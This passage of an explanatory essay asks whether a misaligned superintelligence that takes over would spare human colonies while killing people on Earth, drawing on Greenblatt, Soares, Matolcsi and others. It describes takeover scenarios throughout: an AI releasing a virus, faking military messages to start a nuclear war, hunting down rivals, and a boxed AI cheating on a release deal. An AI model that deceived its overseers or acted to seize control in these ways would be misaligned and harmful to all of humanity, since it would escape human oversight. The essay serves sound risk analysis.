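Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means actually being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, not a mild liking that any larger gain outweighs. He accepts that a system which cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people. But he thinks humans often have other kinds of motive, and that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The first commenter replied that setting aside a share for each concern describes some human behaviour well but is a poor description of an AI trained by trial and reward.

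This dispute matters more for Earth than for a colony. If the system delayed expansion by a month to save people on Earth, it would lose about as much as if it gave up 1.7 billion stars, while a distant colony needs at most one star. The table compares four systems. The figure of 1,000 stars is invented.

| How the system cares about people | Leaves colonists a star of their own? | Waits a month to save people on Earth? |
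|---|---|---|
| Only lets them break ties | No | No |
| Values them as much as the light of 1,000 stars, however many it has | Yes | No |
| Will give up a trillionth of all it can reach, or 100 million stars | Yes | No |
| Will give up a billionth of all it can reach, or 100 billion stars | Yes | Yes |

The peach argument is a good reason to doubt that a slight preference would save Earth, but a weaker one to doubt that it would save a colony. The colonists only have to be worth more to the system than what it could make with one star. That could still be a lot, because a star can power an enormous amount of computing. If the system took the star but left a million colonists the power they use, the value they would need to have to it would be nearly 40 million billion times lower.

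The first commenter also suggested that a weak preference might determine a single choice but not hold over a long plan, if the system chooses with some randomness. Suppose a system decides every year whether to spare a colony and spares it 999 times out of 1,000. The colony then has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The system could prevent this by binding itself once to spare the colony, but it would have to care enough to do that.

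### Could anybody pay for the colonists?

A system that doesn't care about people could still spare them if someone offered it something it wanted in return. The colonists themselves are the least likely to have anything to offer. Optimists often cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

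In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, one needs 26 hours of labour and the other 50. If the first makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, they need 25 and 45 hours. But the arithmetic assumes both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the other's land.

A colonist who uses 10 kilowatts uses as much power as 500 machines that each run on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. If the system could build machines as capable as people at that efficiency, nothing the colonists made would be worth the electricity they used. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault may well want a cookie, but he can buy the same one elsewhere for less.

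The prospect of trading with aliens might give an AI a stronger reason to preserve people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Yudkowsky, in a brief remark on the exchange between Christiano and Soares, said that he sometimes mentions the possibility of being "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later". This would help people only if the AI expected to meet aliens who care about humans and have something it wants. Even then, colonists may not benefit, because a recording is much easier to keep for a billion years than a colony, and an AI that had scanned people on Earth would already have plenty of recordings to sell.

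Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* for AIs to read, unfriendly ones in particular. He tells them that exterminating humanity is against their interest for several instrumental reasons.

*Acausal trade* is an exchange between parties who can never communicate. Each keeps its side of the bargain because it predicts that the other will do the same. Suppose that in some unreachable part of the universe, a civilisation that cares about people has kept control of its AIs. It could make some paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser here could spare some humans in return. The idea relies on *logical decision theories*, under which an agent considers how other agents' choices depend on the way it reasons, even when it can't physically affect them.

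Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that people mistake agents who reason this way for friendly ones. A paperclip maximiser cooperates only when cooperating gets it more paperclips. He imagines people who have such a system locked in a box and will let it out in return for half the universe. They can't read its mind well enough to know whether it will keep the deal, so they guess that there is a 50 percent chance. An expected quarter of the universe sounds good to them, so they open the box. They would have made the same guess about a system that meant to cheat, so it cheats and ends up with twice as many paperclips.

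The bargain works only if people's decision depends on what the system will really do later. Soares thinks anyone who understood its mind well enough to predict this could more easily build a friendly AI. Colonists would be in an even weaker position, because after a takeover they would have nothing left to withhold. They resemble another of his examples, a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with the rock, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the agent does.

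Unlike the colonists, a distant civilisation would have something to offer, but the system can accept only if it reasons in a way that allows this. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that agents who follow acausal decision theories won't necessarily gain more resources than others, so competition doesn't guarantee that the winning system would follow such a theory. Christiano also relies on a related idea, that an AI may have reason to cooperate because similar minds elsewhere would then tend to do so too. Soares says this idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

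### Doubt about whether the world is real

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a version of the trade that uses simulations. If humanity succeeds in building a superintelligence that shares its values, humanity should later simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe if it promptly rewrites itself so that it will never harm humans, and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before rewriting itself, it gets at most a server to run on.

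A new misaligned AI in the real world would know that it might be in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to this. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses the use of one with probability 1 − *p*. Sparing Earth is worth it if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which holds when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Matolcsi doesn't discuss colonies, but his offer has consequences for them. He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to how many people the AI killed, but would still give it two if it permanently left some population alive and free. A system that had killed everyone on Earth could therefore still get two planets by sparing Mars, which would be worth it if *p* were above a third. However, he would also give two planets to an AI that destroyed people's bodies but ran digital copies of them with similar experiences. The system could then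 scan the colonists, use Mars and still get two planets. The promise he asks for concerns people living on Earth, so a system that kept it to the letter might still attack a colony.

Soares had replied that simulations of him may well exist somewhere, but that he sees no particular reason to expect their makers to reward a paperclip maximiser for sparing people. Matolcsi answers that the people most likely to simulate Earth just before a takeover are descendants of humans who survived it. Someone then suggested to Soares that the AI could make a similar trade with branches of history in which humanity succeeded. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such branches are as real as ours. According to Matolcsi, Soares grudgingly accepted that this might work but raised three objections.

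The survivors might not know what to offer, because one AI would want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks simulations avoid this problem because the AI is present and can say or show what it wants. The survivors might also prefer to use their resources for something else. Matolcsi replies that a few people would be enough to supply the resources, and that he plans to be one of them.

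Soares's most serious objection is that the branches where humanity succeeds may carry almost no weight. Suppose that 75 quantum events, each as likely as a coin toss, would have had to go differently for humanity to succeed. The successful branches would then have about 1/(4 × 10²²) of the weight of ours. If the survivors offered all 10²⁰ stars in reach, the offer would be worth less than three thousandths of a star to the paperclip maximiser in our branch, so, as Soares says, they would struggle to buy us even one star. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and he thinks we should in any case count from 200 years ago, when many more outcomes were still possible.

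However, a small colony doesn't need a star. A million settlers use about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's output, so even on Soares's figures, the survivors could pay for their power with about a hundred-trillionth of what they owned. The trade would work only if the system had no other use for the colony's world and took offers this small seriously. Soares's objection is much stronger against buying back Earth, because a delay there would lose the system many stars.

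### A system that wants people dead or changed

If an AI needs only a slight liking for people to spare them, because doing so takes few resources, a slight dislike could just as easily lead it to kill them. Christiano mentions that an AI may not like humans very much. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a system willing to use one second of the Sun's energy output to kill a colony could launch more than 6,000 one-tonne probes at it.

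Only hostility would make the system seek out colonists wherever they were. Hiding would not protect them, because the system could never be completely certain it had found everyone and so would have reason to keep looking. They would have much hope of surviving only if they were extremely distant or if the system was too impatient to value results centuries away.

A system could also change people without wanting them dead. Training rewards an AI for behaviour that people approve of, and it might end up wanting the approval itself. Greenblatt mentions, as an unlikely outcome, an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it strongly. Such a system would have a use for colonists. A system with an ideal of humanity like the one Soares describes might want to replace them with something closer to that ideal. The commenter who compared peaches and apples lists several preferences of this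 kind, such as making Earth as law-abiding as possible or filling it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. He argues that if tiny motives matter, we have to count these as well as the ones we like.

Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that AIs would actively want to kill people, and puts the chance that this motive causes extinction at about 4 percent. One reason he gives is that an AI that picked up odd goals about people in training would probably, on reflection, care about something less specific than the humans who happen to be alive. That is a reason to expect less hostility toward humans, but also less affection, which is close to what Soares says about care not lasting. Greenblatt can reply that respect for the wishes of existing beings is a general motive that covers humans, while hatred of humans is harder to explain as part of a general motive.

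Christiano's argument for expecting kindness also gives some reason to think that liking is more common than dislike, since companies reward AIs for seeming helpful and not for seeming cruel. But the difference could be small, because human writing also contains a lot of hatred.

### What odds do people give?

Greenblatt has put probabilities on these considerations. His estimate covers deaths from rapid industrial growth after a takeover, and leaves out people whom AIs kill in order to win or because they want them dead. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that a race, impatience or failure to act defeats it. That leaves a 68 percent chance, which he rounds to 70, that the motivation exists and is not defeated.

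He then gives a 30 percent chance to a much stronger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which would probably overcome these obstacles. This lowers the 20 percent to about 15. The possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly improves the odds slightly. He ends with about a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

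The starting figure of 85 percent combines kindness and trade. Greenblatt thinks each is more likely than not, and that trade is the more likely of the two. For example, a 50 percent chance of kindness and an independent 70 percent chance of a trade-based reason would together give 85 percent. Someone who rejected the trade-based reasons and put kindness at 10 to 15 percent would get 8 to 12 percent at this first step, instead of 68 percent.

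All of these figures are personal judgements. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and one reader doubted that anyone knows enough to put a number on it. Soares thinks the ways a system might care about people are so varied that people would mostly just end up dead, but he wasn't sure whether he would put the chance of that above 90 percent. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online resource for their book, he and Yudkowsky call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare themselves to someone who shouts to a friend that the poison he is about to drink will kill him, even though a brilliant doctor might still save him.

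## When would a colony survive although people on Earth do not?

All of these odds are for people on Earth. A colony lowers the risk of extinction only in the cases where everyone on Earth dies and the colonists live. If a misaligned superintelligence spares Earth, humanity survives without the colony, and if it kills everyone in both places, the colony hasn't helped. The colony's value as insurance is therefore

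P(everyone on Earth dies) × P(the colony survives, given that everyone on Earth dies).

The second factor can be much smaller than the colony's overall chance of surviving a takeover, because a system that has killed everyone on Earth is likely to be thorough. Suppose half of all systems that take over kill every human they can find. The other half never attack a colony, but one in five of them kills everyone on Earth by accident. Out of 100 takeovers, the colony survives 50, and people on Earth also survive 40 of those. Everyone on Earth dies in the other 60 takeovers, and the colony survives only ten of these, or one in six.

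Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, applies similar reasoning to bunkers and other shelters on Earth. Building one is a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He puts runaway AI among the "overkill" scenarios, because a force that powerful could probably destroy any survivors easily. Like Thorstad's question about the Martians, this concerns only what the system could do.

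### The Sentinelese and the colony on Pluto

An AI that kills nearly everyone has not caused extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in many scattered places and don't all depend on modern infrastructure, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. Beckstead's list of likely survivors includes the crews of nuclear submarines, which can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and over a hundred peoples who have almost no contact with the rest of the world.

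In a comment on Rendall's post, Titotal compared colonists on Pluto with one of these peoples, the Sentinelese, because many reasons for an AI to kill one group would apply to the other. Anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction on Earth must think it would kill even people as remote and harmless as the Sentinelese. If so, being remote and harmless doesn't seem to offer much protection, and settling Pluto wouldn't reduce the risk by much.

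| Why the Sentinelese would die | Would colonists on Pluto die for the same reason? |
|---|---|
| The system wants all the matter and energy it can use | Yes, once its machines get that far |
| It wants every human dead | Yes |
| It fears that survivors will build a rival AI | Yes, and they are the greater worry, since they have computers |
| Its factories heat the air and the oceans | No |
| It releases a virus to win the takeover | No, unless it also sends the virus to Pluto |

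Titotal's argument works whenever the system has a reason to kill the Sentinelese in particular. Without such a reason, heat and viruses could still kill them because they live on the same planet as the factories and the fighting. A colony's value as insurance comes mostly from cases like this, where people on Earth die without being targeted.

### How colonists could outlive people on Earth

An AI that is still trying to take control has a reason to kill people on Earth that may not apply to colonists. In the comments on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, one reader argues that a system only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. The reader adds that once the system had enough robots to manage without people, releasing a killer virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. A colony months away by ship could do little to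 interfere and would probably escape the infection. Beckstead also suggests that a pandemic designed to kill everyone may be one of the very few disasters in which people in a refuge might be the only survivors.

Greenblatt doubts that takeovers would usually be so deadly, because human coups kill surprisingly few people and mass killing could provoke a stronger response from an enemy that the AI could otherwise overcome gradually. One commenter replied that coup leaders need people to rule over, whereas an AI doesn't. Another suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war by faking military messages. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, which would leave billions of people on Earth, so humanity wouldn't need the colony to survive.

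The colony would also have to avoid falling under the AI's control during the takeover. Settlers would probably bring their software from Earth, and if a copy of the misaligned system ran their air supply, it could take over both places at once. Even colonists who avoided this would then live near a system that controlled Earth, and it might attack them later to prevent a rival from emerging.

Industrial growth could kill everyone on Earth without harming Mars, but the colonists would gain little time unless the growth then stopped. Waste heat equal to half of the sunlight that Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 30 degrees. Industry that large would use the Sun's entire output after about 33 more doublings, which would take 15 months if it doubled every two weeks, or 19 years if it doubled every seven months. A Mars colony that relied on sunlight would therefore outlast people on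 Earth by two decades at most.

A colony would survive longer only if the system ruined Earth and then had no use for Mars. This could happen if its goal concerned only Earth and it could achieve that goal with Earth's materials. It could also happen if the system were so impatient that it always preferred a quick gain on Earth to a slower one elsewhere. Ordinary impatience wouldn't be enough, because Mars is so close.

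The system might also break down after killing everyone on Earth. *A Map*, a forum post that lists ways advanced AI could fail, includes systems that halt late in their development for technical or "philosophical" reasons. Killing everyone might take much less skill than running an industrial civilisation afterwards. A system could release a well-designed virus and then ruin itself with a faulty change to its own code. Or it could start a nuclear war that left too few robots and power stations for it to rebuild.

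Colonists would do best in this case, since nothing would be left to hunt or guard them and they could eventually return to Earth. Garrett argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that if one planet falls to misaligned AI, people elsewhere "may survive and immediately learn from these failures". That could happen only if the AI did not spread beyond the planet. Even then, the colony would save humanity from extinction only if the virus or the war had also killed the submarine crews and the isolated peoples on Earth.

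Distance could keep a colony alive for a time, whatever the system's motives. If the colony were 100 light years away, about eight generations would live there between the launch of an attack and its arrival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes avoiding extinction for a set period from avoiding it altogether, and these colonists would have avoided it for two centuries.

### When Earth survives and the colony does not

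A system could also spare Earth and destroy a colony. Greenblatt expects that an AI that built more in space to avoid ruining Earth would be delayed by less than three years, and probably less than one. The commenter he was answering had imagined such an AI starting on the Moon and then moving to Mercury. Colonists in either place would be in the way, and an AI that cared only about Earth's forests and oceans would have no reason to move them somewhere safer.

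An AI might also consider itself safe from people on Earth, whom it could watch closely, but not from a colony twenty light years away that it couldn't police. Some settlements would die even without an attack. Christopher Lankhof's essay *Security Among The Stars* warns that a settlement that can't sustain itself may die even if the catastrophe never reaches it. Such a settlement is not a colony in the sense used here, but the first settlements on Mars will probably depend on supplies from Earth. If a takeover stopped the supply ships, the settlers could die while most people on Earth lived.

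None of this reduces the colony's value as insurance against extinction, since people on Earth survive, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to move there.

### A worked estimate

We can roughly estimate the insurance value by adding up the chances of extinction in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research: 15 percent from industrial expansion, 4 percent from AIs that actively want to kill people, and 5 percent from the takeover itself. The last figure applies only if industry doesn't cause extinction, so the total is between 23 and 24 percent, which he rounds to about 25.

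He defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them drastically against their will, or turns them into digital copies in a way they would reject on reflection. People who choose to become digital copies count as alive, but humans an AI later simulates or recreates don't prevent extinction.

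Greenblatt's notes don't mention colonies, so the table treats his figures as the chances that everyone on Earth dies. The colony's chances of survival are invented.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone on Earth | Colony's chance of surviving if it does | Reduction in the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Active motives | 4% | 5% | 0.2 points |
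| The takeover itself | 5% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| Total | 24% | | 4.2 points |

The colony reduces the chance of extinction after a takeover from about 24 percent to about 20 percent. More than half of the reduction comes from the takeover itself, which accounts for only a fifth of the risk. The inputs are invented, and changing them changes the result a good deal.

| Assumption about the system or the colony | Survival: industry | Survival: motives | Survival: takeover | Reduction in the risk of extinction |
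|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10% | 5% | 50% | 4.2 points |
| The system hunts down possible rivals | 10% | 5% | 10% | 2.2 points |
| The system rarely stops growing | 2% | 5% | 50% | 3 points |
| It hunts rivals and rarely stops growing | 2% | 5% | 10% | 1 point |
| The colony is 200 light years away and probes travel at half the speed of light | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24 points |

The last row depends entirely on Greenblatt's 300-year limit. The probes would take 400 years to arrive, so the colony would count as having survived even if the probes were already on their way. With a limit of a thousand years, the colony's chances would again depend on the system's motives.

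In a later reply to a commenter, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of something like extinction from industrial expansion from 15 percent to about 25 percent. With the first set of survival chances, the colony would then remove 5.2 percentage points of risk. Lankhof is more doubtful about colonies and lists rogue AI among the dangers that settling other planets leaves unchanged.

These reductions apply only if a takeover happens and a self-sufficient colony already exists. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10 percent and the chance that the colony is ready in time is 5 percent. The 4.2 points then shrink to about 0.02 points, or one chance in 5,000. Garrett expects AI to come first, but a commenter on Lankhof's essay thinks it plausible that a colony could provide a useful backup by 2050 or 2060, before it could fully support itself, because the colonists could wait out a disaster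 and return to repopulate Earth. This works against a pandemic, but not against a superintelligence that is still there.

Another commenter guessed that very good shelters on Earth would be far cheaper than colonies and provide most of the benefits. Shelters might work nearly as well as colonies against a virus, though a commenter who preferred colonies replied that one careless resident could let it in. If industry boiled the oceans and took the planet apart, no shelter would survive, but a colony might still have a small chance.

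### Surviving is not the same as being safe

A colony may survive only because the system guards it and never lets anyone leave. Rendall makes the related point, in reply to a commenter, that an attacker might want to conquer a settlement instead of destroying it, which could cause enormous suffering without extinction.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form it can't escape. According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the destruction doesn't have to be complete, as long as very little of the potential remains. Even locking in the present state of the world could qualify if humanity could have achieved far more. Ord's example is permanently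 giving up further technological progress, which is close to what guards would force on a colony. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time but loses most of what life could have offered.

By this definition, nearly every permanent takeover is an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone survives it. The colony prevents the catastrophe only if it is free afterwards, most likely because the system has broken down. If one in ten of the surviving colonies in the first table were free, the colony would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe after a takeover by 0.4 percentage points. Greenblatt likewise says that a takeover that left people alive would still take away their power and probably make the future much worse. He therefore doesn't think people should act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover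 is 10 percent rather than 90.

Humanity could lose almost all of its potential future without going extinct. A guarded colony that kept a steady population of a million for the next five billion years, with lives of 80 years, would be home to about 60 trillion people, some 500 times as many as have ever been born. This would be a tiny share of what humanity could have had with billions of galaxies, and judged by that share, the colony would be a near-total loss. It would still be much better than extinction to someone who cares whether there are people at all.

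People who care most about those already alive put less weight on whether a colony survives. In *Interstellar civilization operating on technology indistinguishable from magic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says that the difference between killing everyone and killing most people matters much less than longtermists believe. (Longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.) On this view, a colony of a million saves at most a million of the roughly eight billion people alive, and it makes little difference whether their descendants reach another galaxy. Life under guard could be nearly as good as freedom if the colonists lived well.

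Beckstead concludes that refuges on Earth would be an expensive way to save lives, but might be a cheap way to allow future generations to exist. The figures above lead to a similar result. With a 10 percent chance of takeover and a colony that already exists, the 4.2 points would save about 4,200 colonists on average. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die after a takeover, so reducing its chance from 10 percent to 9 percent would save about 40 million people on average.
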